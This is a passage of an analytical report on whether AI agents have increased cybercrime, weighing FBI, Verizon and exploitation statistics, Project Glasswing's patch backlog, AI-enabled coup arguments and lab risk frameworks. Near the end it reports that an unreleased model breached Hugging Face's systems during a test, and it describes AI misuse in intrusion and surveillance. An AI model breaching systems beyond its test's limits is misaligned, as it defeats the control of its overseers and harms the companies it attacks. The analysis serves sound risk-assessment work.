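| Total losses | Growth speeds up as capable models spread | Growth continues at about its old rate |
| Number of victims | Rises faster than the loss per victim, as small victims become worth attacking | The mix of large and small victims hardly changes |
| Use of software flaws | Attackers exploit more flaws, and sooner | Attackers exploit about as many as before |
| Types of crime | Crimes that agents can carry out grow fastest | All types grow at roughly their earlier rates |

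Criminals have had capable chatbots since the end of 2022 but began using agents widely only in late 2025 and 2026. The FBI's latest yearly figures end in December 2025, so they mostly cover the period when criminals had chatbots but did not yet widely use agents. Of the main statistics, only the counts of exploited software flaws extend into 2026.

### Money lost to fraud

Losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, mostly by American victims, rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). A reader who disagreed with Saxe's *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks* cited this increase as evidence that the predicted wave of AI fraud had arrived, but the figures for the years in between do not support that conclusion.

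| Year | Reported losses | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.1 billion | |
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | 31% a year on average since 2015 |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% |

Losses grew fastest in 2021 and 2022, almost entirely before the release of ChatGPT. If they had then kept growing at their 2015–2020 average rate, they would have reached about $23 billion in 2025, which is more than the actual figure.

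The number of complaints is even weaker evidence of an AI boom. It rose from about 288,000 in 2015 to 792,000 in 2020, but only to 1,009,000 in 2025. The average loss per complaint roughly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, from $5,300 to $20,700. Cheap AI labour ought to produce more victims, including many who lose small amounts, but most of the increase in total losses since 2020 came from larger losses per complaint.

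Investment fraud fits the AI explanation a little better. Complaints about it rose by 52 per cent in 2025 and losses by 32 per cent, so the average loss per complaint fell from about $137,000 to $118,500. This would be expected if smaller thefts had become worthwhile for fraudsters. But the average was about $115,500 in 2023, so it may have fallen only because 2024 was unusually high.

Cryptocurrency schemes took $7.2 billion in 2025, most of the money lost to investment fraud. The FBI attributes them largely to criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run the scams. These groups already have very cheap labour, so a chatbot that writes to victims would save them less than it would save a group that pays its staff.

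For 2025, the FBI also began counting complaints that mention AI. It recorded 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or about 4 per cent of all reported losses. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of that. Without the AI-related losses, the total would still have risen by about 20 per cent over 2024. The FBI warns that many victims do not realise AI was involved. Victims may notice a faked video of a celebrity, but they cannot tell whether an agent chose their names from a list.

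### Ransomware and break-ins

The documented use of agents is greatest in computer intrusion, so a change in harm should appear there first. Ransomware complaints to the FBI rose steadily, by 12 to 14 per cent a year, from 2,825 in 2023 to 3,156 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. Only 16 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI.

The corresponding losses are nearly useless as a measure of harm. They went from $60 million to $12 million to $32 million, but they normally leave out lost business, staff time and the cost of repairs, and some victims report no amount. Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026) also reports that a smaller share of ransomware victims now pay, so total payments could fall even as attacks increase.

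Verizon, the telecommunications company, studies the causes of breaches each year, using its own records and those of incident-response firms, police and others. The 2026 study covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31 per cent of them began with an exploited software flaw. The previous year's share was 20 per cent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. For the first time in the study's 19 years, more breaches began with exploited flaws than with stolen credentials, which accounted for 13 per cent.

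That is a large change for one year, and it fits the argument that AI has made exploits less scarce. It also counts against Saxe's view that attackers can mostly manage without exploits. However, the share may have risen because other routes became harder. The incidents also date from November 2024 to October 2025, before most of the documented use of agents. Verizon describes AI's main effect so far as "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect".

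That quotation comes from Devdiscourse's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says*. The headline is wrong because Verizon counted breaches through any software flaw, whether or not AI had helped anyone find or exploit it.

### How soon attackers use a flaw

Verizon also says AI has cut the time attackers need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours. The fastest attackers may well be that quick, but the typical case is much slower. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, analysed 495 flaws whose first known exploitation was in the first half of 2026. The median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of its use was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025.

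A fall of a third in a year is substantial, but attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, which Garrity considers in line with 2024 and 2025. The speed-up therefore seems to be in flaws that had been public for more than a month, which firms had had time to fix.

If attackers were using AI to find many new flaws before anyone else, the share of exploited flaws that are used on or before the day of their publication would rise. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) put this share at 23.6 per cent in 2024 and 29 per cent in 2025. It fell to 23.4 per cent in the first half of 2026, when far more capable models existed.

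The number of published flaws rose by 45 per cent over the previous six months, but the number of newly exploited ones rose by only 10 per cent. Exploitation can begin months or years after publication, so the 2026 exploitation figures will grow.

Some ransomware groups relied on unpublished flaws before the latest models arrived. VulnCheck (2026) found that 56 per cent of the 2025 flaws linked to ransomware first became known because attackers were already using them. A group that pays well for such flaws would have an obvious use for a model that finds them, even if most criminals would not.

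### Why the totals do not isolate AI

An increase in any of these figures could come from AI, other changes in crime or a change in how crime is counted. Unreported crime is one source of error. If 10 per cent of victims report one year and 13 per cent the next, recorded losses rise by 30 per cent with no change in crime.

What gets recorded also changes over time. Garrity attributes much of the rise in exploited flaws since 2024 to companies that began systematically cataloguing weaknesses in WordPress add-ons. Phishing complaints to the FBI fell by more than a third between 2023 and 2025, but complaints from people over 60 rose from 2,856 to 48,064. Fraudsters may have targeted older people more, but such a large rise while the total fell suggests that how complaints were recorded also changed.

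Counts of exploited flaws can differ widely between sources. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck lists 495 newly exploited flaws, while Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists 239 under active exploitation and the US government's catalogue lists 82. Flashpoint describes the gap between its count and the government's as "a 191% increase", but the figure compares two lists and does not measure growth over time. Rapid7's *Nearly Two-Thirds of Vulnerabilities Exploited in Q2 2026 Required No User Interaction* (2026) reports a rise of up to 40 per cent in newly exploited flaws, while VulnCheck reports 10 per cent, though the two cover different periods.

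Even with better counting, there would be no comparison group, because nobody can observe the same criminals in the same year without AI. Losses reported to the FBI have grown by 21 to 64 per cent a year since 2020. Growth in that range would put the 2026 total between about $25 billion and $34 billion, so AI could add several billion dollars without making the total look unusual.

Disclosures by AI companies identify AI's part in an operation, but they can't be scaled up to a total. Anthropic chose notable cases for its September report, and Guru and colleagues chose 832 accounts that had detailed records.

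The flat trends are therefore weak evidence that AI has had little effect, and a 10% increase in successful fraud or ransomware by the end of 2025 could easily have gone unnoticed. The trends do rule out a tenfold increase, which would have been hard to miss.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Some of AI's effect on crime may be hidden because defenders use the same models. In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave its first 50 or so partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) announced about 150 more partners in June.

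Partners that own their code have acted quickly on the results. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, compared with 22 after earlier tests with Claude Opus 4.6 (Recorded Future, 2026). Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Outside the project, customers of an Anthropic product used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

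Open-source software is a harder case because its maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic scans it with Mythos Preview and other Claude models and publishes running totals. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
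| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number without one tripled. Between those dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the existing backlog even if Anthropic reported nothing more. Another 30,000 or so possible flaws had not yet reached maintainers.

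The backlog somewhat overstates the danger. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and some of the 3,225 reports sent to them without an independent check are probably mistaken. Outside security firms had confirmed 94 per cent of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, but some real flaws are minor. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical and agreed with that rating for only 62 per cent.

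Maintainers were more sceptical still. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, of the flaws both Claude and the maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Garrity also found that Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 fixed flaws, while Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard, and that 245 findings had been withdrawn.

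Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost nothing had been patched. His complaint was fair then and remains mostly fair for open-source software, but it is less fair for companies such as Mozilla. The programme has made some widely used software safer, though by less than its headline counts of serious flaws suggest.

### Why a fix takes longer than a find

A model can search for flaws in many programs at once, but each fix passes through a series of people. Someone has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report. The maintainer then has to change the code without breaking anything that depends on it. Anthropic says that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers have asked it to send reports more slowly.

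After a software maker releases a patch, every organisation that uses the software has to install it. Suppose a model finds a flaw in Larkfield's parcel-tracking software and the maker releases a patch two weeks later. Larkfield takes another 43 days to install it because its technicians have to test it with the old order system. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the patched version with the previous one and work out how to attack firms that have not updated. A model that found the flaw twice as fast would not shorten those 43 days.

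Organisations typically take 43 days to fix a flaw completely. The figure was 32 days a year earlier, according to CIS's *Security Stagflation*, which draws on Verizon's data. The median organisation also faced about 50 per cent more critical flaws than the year before. *2026 Verizon DBIR* (Underhill, 2026) reports that organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws attackers were known to be exploiting.

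The delay is worst for organisations with little money or few technicians. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, gives priority to hospitals, transport, power and water, along with widely used open-source projects without a large company behind them. Owners of network devices that the manufacturer no longer supports are even worse off, since they may never receive a patch.

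### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The case for defenders, which Rescorla attributes to Holley of Mozilla, is that a program contains a finite number of flaws. Fixing a flaw protects every user who updates, whereas an attacker has to break into each victim separately. Developers can also check new code before they release it. If they remove flaws faster than they add them, attackers will eventually have little left to find.

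AI might also let developers replace whole programs instead of repairing them. Many serious flaws come from mistakes in handling memory, which newer programming languages such as Rust largely prevent. Rewriting old software used to cost too much, but in 2026 developers used an Anthropic model to move Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to Rust in less than two weeks. Rescorla is cautious about this remedy because so much new code is hard to review and may introduce different flaws.

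He thinks attackers have the advantage for now and may keep it for some time. They have similar tools, so they are likely to find the same flaws and use them before patches reach most users. He adds that Mozilla's success is a poor guide because it had early access to Mythos Preview, whereas most developers will get such a model at the same time as attackers.

In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, Schneier argues that computers separated the ability to do damage from the skill it once required, and that AI is widening the gap. People who spend years learning a dangerous skill usually absorb their profession's ethics, and he worries about attackers who get the ability from a model without learning those ethics. He expects safeguards to help for only a few months, because people will share open models that lack them, and he concludes that defenders must use AI too.

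Schneier's forecast depends on his claim that smaller open models, especially in groups, are as good as the leading ones. The published cases give reason to doubt that claim. The operator in Taiwan who relied on altered open models got frequent errors from them, and criminals still pay for stolen access to commercial models. His argument would be much stronger if open models caught up.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic also expects a risky period in which people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly, followed by one in which software is much safer. The two sides disagree about how long the first period will last and how much damage attackers will do in it. Garrity believes access to the best models helps defenders more than attackers, and calls the impact so far "real but modest". Of 1,061 flaws that researchers found with AI's help, attackers are known to have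 exploited 14, or 1.3 per cent, about the same rate as for all flaws.

That comparison is weaker than it looks because it covers only flaws that researchers found and reported, not those that attackers found with their own models and kept secret. The share of flaws exploited by the day of publication stayed steady, which is better evidence that attackers had not gained an advantage by mid-2026, though they may still know of some flaws that no one else has found.

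Fraud accounted for 85 per cent of the losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2025. Even if defenders fixed every software vulnerability, most of these losses would remain, because a patch cannot stop someone from sending their savings to a fake investment adviser.

### Measurements that could settle the question

Researchers could learn more about AI's role in fraud by comparing types of crime than by waiting for larger totals. In some frauds, an AI agent can write the messages, but a courier has to collect gold from the victim in person. The FBI received about 725 complaints of this kind in 2025, with losses of $312 million. If AI labour is driving the growth in fraud, similar schemes that take payment online should grow faster than those that need a courier, and the gap should widen as models improve.

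Surveys of randomly chosen households and small firms would reduce under-reporting, and they should record attempts as well as losses. If attempts rose sharply while losses held steady, that would mean friction was offsetting the attackers' gain. A rise in small losses would fit the prediction that cheaper attacks let attackers reach new victims.

For software, the useful measure is how long organisations remain exposed. To measure this, researchers would record, for a single set of flaws, when each flaw became known, when a patch appeared, when attackers first exploited the flaw and when most users had installed the patch. Existing studies measure these intervals on different sets of flaws, so they cannot show whether attackers are getting faster relative to defenders.

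Incident responders could test most directly whether AI is adding to crime by checking a random sample of break-ins for traces of agents and publishing the results every quarter, including failed attacks. If agents appeared in half of all break-ins but the total number stayed on its old trend, AI would mostly be doing work that criminals used to do themselves. If the total rose with the agents' share, and rose fastest in the kinds of attack where agents were most common, AI would probably be leading to crimes that would not otherwise have happened.

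## Whether this is a new category of risk

AI could cause more crimes without creating a new category of risk, just as burglaries can double in a year without becoming a different crime. People who disagree about whether the risk is new often have different standards for what counts as new.

### Four meanings of "new category"

| What might be new | What it would mean for Larkfield Parcels | What the documented cyber operations show |
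|---|---|---|
| The kind of harm | Its customers suffer something no thief could have done to them before | Nothing new, since theft, extortion, spying and exposure are all old |
| The causal route to a known harm | Agents, rather than a person, work out how to reach the customer database | New for the technical stages of an intrusion |
| The people able to cause it | Someone who could not have broken in alone now can | New for some people with modest skills, less clearly for beginners |
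| The fit of existing controls | Protections that used to be adequate no longer are | Mixed |

A risk can be new in one of these senses without being new in the others. Proponents who concede that attackers use familiar techniques weaken their case very little, because most of them claim a new route or new people rather than a new harm.

Whether existing controls work against agents matters most in deciding what firms and governments should do. Patches and a second login step stop an agent much as they stop a person, which is why CISA's advice about attack frameworks consisted of familiar measures. But a firm's protection also depends on its assumptions about attackers. If Larkfield decided against better security because robbing it took too long to be worthwhile, agents have made that decision out of date, even if the thief uses only old techniques.

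### Marginal risk depends on the baseline

The marginal risk of AI is the risk it adds beyond existing means of doing harm. It depends on which means count as "existing", and the laboratories use different baselines for different purposes.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, sets five conditions for tracking a danger closely. One is that the risk be "net new", meaning that nobody could bring about the same outcome at the same scale, at the same cost or with the same kind of attacker using the tools available around 2021. A difference of degree can therefore be enough. If an attack took ten specialists in 2021 and one amateur can carry it out with AI now, the risk is net new even though the attack was already possible.

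Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "marginal risk analysis" to mean a comparison with other AI systems. For example, a developer might argue that its model adds little risk because rival models already pose much the same risk.

The two baselines can give very different answers. Suppose attackers would do $100 million of damage a year with the tools of 2021 and $140 million with ten similar AI models on the market. AI as a whole adds $40 million. If one developer withdraws its model, most of its criminal users switch to another and the damage falls only to $139 million, so that developer can truthfully say its model adds $1 million. The other nine can say the same, but the ten figures total only $10 million, so no developer accounts for the remaining $30 million.

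Both companies have rules limiting this reasoning. Anthropic has committed to acknowledging when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other models. Its board and an independent trust must approve any decision to proceed that relies heavily on the comparison with rivals. OpenAI's rules allow it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

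The right baseline for deciding whether AI has created a new category of risk is a world without capable models. Comparing a company with its rivals shows only what that company's restraint would achieve.

### When a change of degree is enough

Computer worms are a useful precedent because they did old kinds of damage in a new way. Before worms, an attacker who wanted to damage 10,000 machines had to reach each one, so his effort limited the damage. A worm removed that limit by spreading itself. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan describe the resulting imbalance between attackers and defenders as unprecedented. They write that for a short period, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

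Cybercrime sold as a service is a different precedent. Security researchers treat it as a distinct phenomenon even though it brought no new harm and needed no new technique. They do so because it let unskilled people buy the results of other people's skill, and because it gave police a new kind of target, since closing one supplier could affect all its customers, at least until they found another. The absence of new techniques is therefore a poor argument against a new category.

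These cases suggest treating an increase in an existing risk as a new kind of risk when it breaks an assumption people had relied on, such as "damage is limited by the attacker's effort" or "only skilled people can do this". If those assumptions still hold, even a tenfold increase calls for more of the existing defences, but a smaller increase that breaks one may call for different defences.

By this standard, AI agents are more like the trade in criminal services than like worms. In the experiment with penetration testers, the gain was roughly two to four times, so damage still depends on effort, though less closely. The operator rents skill, as the customers of criminal services did, but she rents it from a lawful company and has to direct the work herself. A sceptic could reasonably call this the latest stage of cybercrime as a service.

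The rule most likely to stop holding is that small targets are not worth attacking. Agents that are cheap to run could make them worthwhile, but the FBI's figures through the end of 2025 showed no surge in small losses.

### What the ATT&CK catalogue shows

MITRE ATT&CK, the public catalogue of attackers' techniques, contains evidence for both sides. When Guru and colleagues matched the activity of the 832 banned accounts to the version then in use, all 13,873 recorded actions fitted existing entries, covering 482 techniques. Apparently, a year of AI misuse had produced no techniques that were missing from the catalogue.

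The perfect fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because a procedure designed to find known techniques is not very good at detecting unknown ones. The study also does not explain how it would have recorded an action that matched no known technique.

The evidence for a new category is that the catalogue at the time had no entry for an agent that runs a whole operation, decides in real time where to go next, or acts on a system with no person involved. GTG-1002, the espionage group of 2025, received the maximum risk score of 100 although it used only 30 techniques. Dozens of users whom Anthropic rated medium risk used about as many, and several low-risk users used more. A defender comparing lists of techniques would have had little reason to single out GTG-1002 as the most dangerous.

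However, ATT&CK lists what attackers do to computers. It doesn't count choosing which machine to attack next as a technique, even when a human team leader makes the choice. The gap therefore shows that the catalogue does not cover how attackers organise their work, which is what agents have changed. The high score is also partly due to the scoring method, which gives points for the model's contribution and so favours operations in which agents did most of the work.

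Anthropic has been discussing with MITRE how the catalogue could cover such behaviour, and has proposed categories that each span several existing techniques. Investigators could then count operations run by agents, which they cannot do from lists of techniques alone. This count would be useful even to people who think the underlying risk is old.

### Ability and motive

Two broader arguments for novelty start from what used to prevent people from doing great harm. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that AI breaks a link between ability and motive. His argument has four premises:

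1. Mass killing requires both the ability and the wish to do it.
2. Few people have the ability, and they seldom have the wish.
3. AI could give the ability to people who have the wish but lack the skill.
4. If enough such people have the ability, sooner or later one of them will use it.

An invented example shows why this could matter. Suppose a country has 10,000 people with the skill to start an epidemic, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of wanting to. The expected number of dangerous people is 0.01. Suppose another 1,000 people want to kill on that scale but lack the skill. If AI gave it to 1 per cent of them, the country would have about ten dangerous people, roughly a thousand times as many as before, although nobody's motives had changed.

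Premise 2 is plausible but hard to test. Amodei argues that someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a stable personality and a lot to lose. He names exceptions himself: the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins, and Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 14 people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995. He is probably right that people with both the ability and the motive are rare, but nobody has counted the skilled people who want to do such harm and never act on it. Even if ability and motive were unrelated, a weaker form of the argument would still hold, because spreading the ability would produce more people with both.

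The evidence on premise 3 is mixed. According to Amodei, Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas. By January 2026, he thought models without safeguards were probably close to being able to help someone with a science or engineering degree outside biology through the whole process of producing a weapon. Active Site's laboratory trial found no clear benefit for novices in the summer of 2025, but it was too small to rule out a doubling.

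Physical bottlenecks also count against premise 3, though Amodei gives a reason not to rely on them too much. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. He adds that no US federal rule required them to screen orders for dangerous sequences.

Amodei thinks the best objection to premise 4 is that people who could use a model for mass killing may not want to. A biological attack might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and could take months of patient work that most disturbed people would not complete. Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection" because motives change and some terrorists do plan for a long time, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 did. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he thinks the risk is serious over several years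 and millions of people. His reply is a good reason to take precautions, because a single attack could kill millions, but it includes no estimate of how likely an attack is.

The argument applies much less well to ordinary cybercrime. Theft is profitable, so skilled people have always had a motive for it, and there is less of a link between skill and restraint for AI to break. Schneier's worry about attackers who gain ability without learning a profession's ethics is a milder version of the same idea. Amodei himself considers cyberattacks a lesser risk than biological attacks, partly because they are much less likely to kill people and partly because defenders have a better chance of keeping up.

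The argument also does not depend on AI being infrastructure. A lone killer would need a model's help with one project, perhaps for months, but would not need a standing workforce or gains that build on each other. If Amodei is right, capable models are a new category of risk because they enable people to cause catastrophic harm who could not do so before. That would be true even if every claim about leverage in cybercrime were wrong.

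### The need for other people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, make an argument that depends directly on AI as labour. They are concerned with small groups, such as the leaders of a government or an AI company, who might use AI to seize power. The reasoning can be set out as follows:

1. Seizing or abusing power on a large scale has required many people's work.
2. Those people can refuse, resign or inform on their leaders, which limits what the leaders can do.
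3. AI workers could do these people's jobs.
4. AI workers would obey whoever controls them.

A leader with enough AI workers could do things that human staff would have prevented. Amodei makes a similar point about autocracies, which have to rely on people who may refuse inhumane orders. He adds that in democracies, a small team with AI tools might get around safeguards meant to stop a government from using its security services against its own citizens.

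A calculation illustrates premise 2. If each of n people who know about a plot independently has a 2 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 0.98ⁿ. That is about 13 per cent with 100 people and about 90 per cent with five, so replacing 95 of the 100 people with software makes the plot about seven times as likely to stay secret. Real conspirators watch and frighten one another, so their decisions are not independent and large plots survive more often than the formula implies. Many officials have also carried out terrible orders willingly, so the need for people is a real but unreliable check on power.

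The surveillance cases are the best evidence for premise 3. One Chinese office used Claude for work that once needed teams of analysts, any of whom might have objected or leaked a file. But AI workers can't yet replace police officers and soldiers, whose refusal has mattered most in many failed coups. Amodei worries about swarms of armed drones because they could replace people who might refuse, though he acknowledges that drones are not yet fully autonomous.

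Premise 4 is false for many current models, which refused some or most of the harmful requests from the operators in Taiwan and Syria. The model's refusals partly replace an employee's, as does the provider's ability to notice abuse and close the account. These safeguards are weakest against the users who most need to be stopped. A criminal can switch to an altered open-weight model, and a government that trains its own model can leave the refusals out. The provider could also be the abuser. Amodei includes AI companies among those whose power people should worry about, though he admits this is awkward for him to say.

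The loss of this check changes less for ordinary criminals. The Larkfield theft needed few people anyway, so agents save the thief the cost and risk of one or two accomplices. The argument is strongest for states and other large organisations, which used to need hundreds of willing people.

### Catastrophe or more crime

Both arguments concern harm that could reach catastrophic scale, but no published case has reached it. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. The losses reported in all 2025 FBI complaints that mentioned AI came to $893 million, which is below the framework's threshold for one incident.

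Such measures also leave out the combined harm of many separate crimes. A million thefts of $1,000 each would cost victims $1 billion, but no single theft would come near the limit. Agents have most clearly made it easier to commit many separate crimes, while rules about catastrophic risk mainly cover single enormous events. Widespread crime could therefore do very large damage without meeting the usual definition of a catastrophe.

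### How official bodies and laboratories classify it

None of the main classifications has a category for AI as operational infrastructure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks by how they arise and puts both cyberattacks and biological weapons under malicious use. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sorts them into four areas of harm, which OpenAI also uses in the framework it wrote to comply with the code and California law. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also divides misuse by area of harm, but covers machine-learning research and misalignment separately.

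| Classification | Main divisions | Where an agent that runs a cyberattack would fall |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | Malicious use |
| EU code, as OpenAI applies it | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Cyber offence |
| OpenAI's own policy | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cybersecurity |
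| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and misalignment | Cyber |
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI, automated research | No division of its own |

The last row is surprising, because Anthropic has made the fullest public case that AI is changing cybercrime. Its policy covers only the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and it handles other misuse through its rules for users. The omission suggests that Anthropic sees cyberattacks as a different order of danger from an engineered pandemic, though it doesn't mean the company considers them unimportant.

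Within each area, the level of risk usually depends on capability, which includes autonomy. In the cyber section of OpenAI's legal framework, the highest of three tiers includes "self-directed campaign orchestration", which is close to the behaviour that ATT&CK did not cover. OpenAI's own policy also lists "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction, but only as a research category, because OpenAI considered the account of how this ability would cause harm too undeveloped to justify close tracking.

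OpenAI comes closest to directly answering whether the risk is new. It rates a model "High" if the model significantly increases existing risks, and "Critical" if it creates a meaningful risk of "a qualitatively new threat vector" with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, the High level includes removing bottlenecks that limit the scale of existing attacks, which is almost exactly what proponents say agents have done for criminals. By OpenAI's standard, the documented operations therefore significantly increase an existing risk.

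On 1 September 2026, however, OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at the Critical level for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on such a system from a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

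The published evidence mostly concerns the discovery and exploitation of flaws. It does not show Astra running a long campaign against an organisation that was defending itself, or criminals using the model in this way. It therefore supports a new category based on what AI can discover more strongly than one based on the sustained work AI can do. The definitions may also change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already revising its policy in August, after another unreleased model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That breach began in a test with no criminal operator, so it falls under misalignment rather than misuse.

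### What the label would change

After deciding that Astra posed a new kind of risk, OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced a broad release on 3 September, but the company initially reserved the most advanced cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI warned that the extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work by defenders.

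A government that accepted the label might go further and control which models companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan call such measures extraordinary to the extent that they act on predicted rather than demonstrated harm, restrict people who did not cause it, or bypass the normal process of making law. They think extraordinary measures need a stronger justification than ordinary regulation, and they doubt that these would work for long. Controls on nuclear weapons could rely on enriched uranium being hard to obtain, but AI has no such bottleneck. Its main methods are public, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep dangerous capabilities scarce, a government would have to impose stricter rules each time the technology spread.

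Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Defenders overcame worms by improving operating systems, testing software automatically, patching faster and paying people who reported flaws, while computers and the internet stayed open to everyone. The automated flaw-finding tools defenders came to rely on were also freely available. Kapoor and Narayanan want similar help for hospitals, schools, power grids and small firms. These measures work whether the attacker uses a leading model, an old one or none, so a government can fund them without first settling whether the risk is new.

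Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience also has a weakness, because it requires legislatures, agencies and thousands of organisations to act, and they consider the US federal government poor at coordinating such work. Politicians find restrictions appealing partly because they can impose them on a few companies. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limits on access might help for a short time, though how much they help depends on what defenders do in that time. A delay of a few months would let many organisations install patches that already exist, but it would barely reduce the backlog of unpatched flaws in open-source software.

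The case for restriction is stronger in biology. Amodei argues that a disease spreads by itself, while detection, vaccines and treatment take time to organise, so much of the damage would come before any response. He therefore relies mainly on preventing models from helping attackers. Anthropic runs filters to do this, and they account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some of its models. He also supports mandatory screening of DNA orders, which Kapoor and Narayanan recommend too. He regards screening as an addition to safeguards on models, while they see it as a way to avoid strong controls on AI development. Screening would catch a dangerous order whether the customer had learned what to buy from a model, a textbook or a colleague. Until suppliers have to screen orders, prevention depends more on limiting what models will explain.
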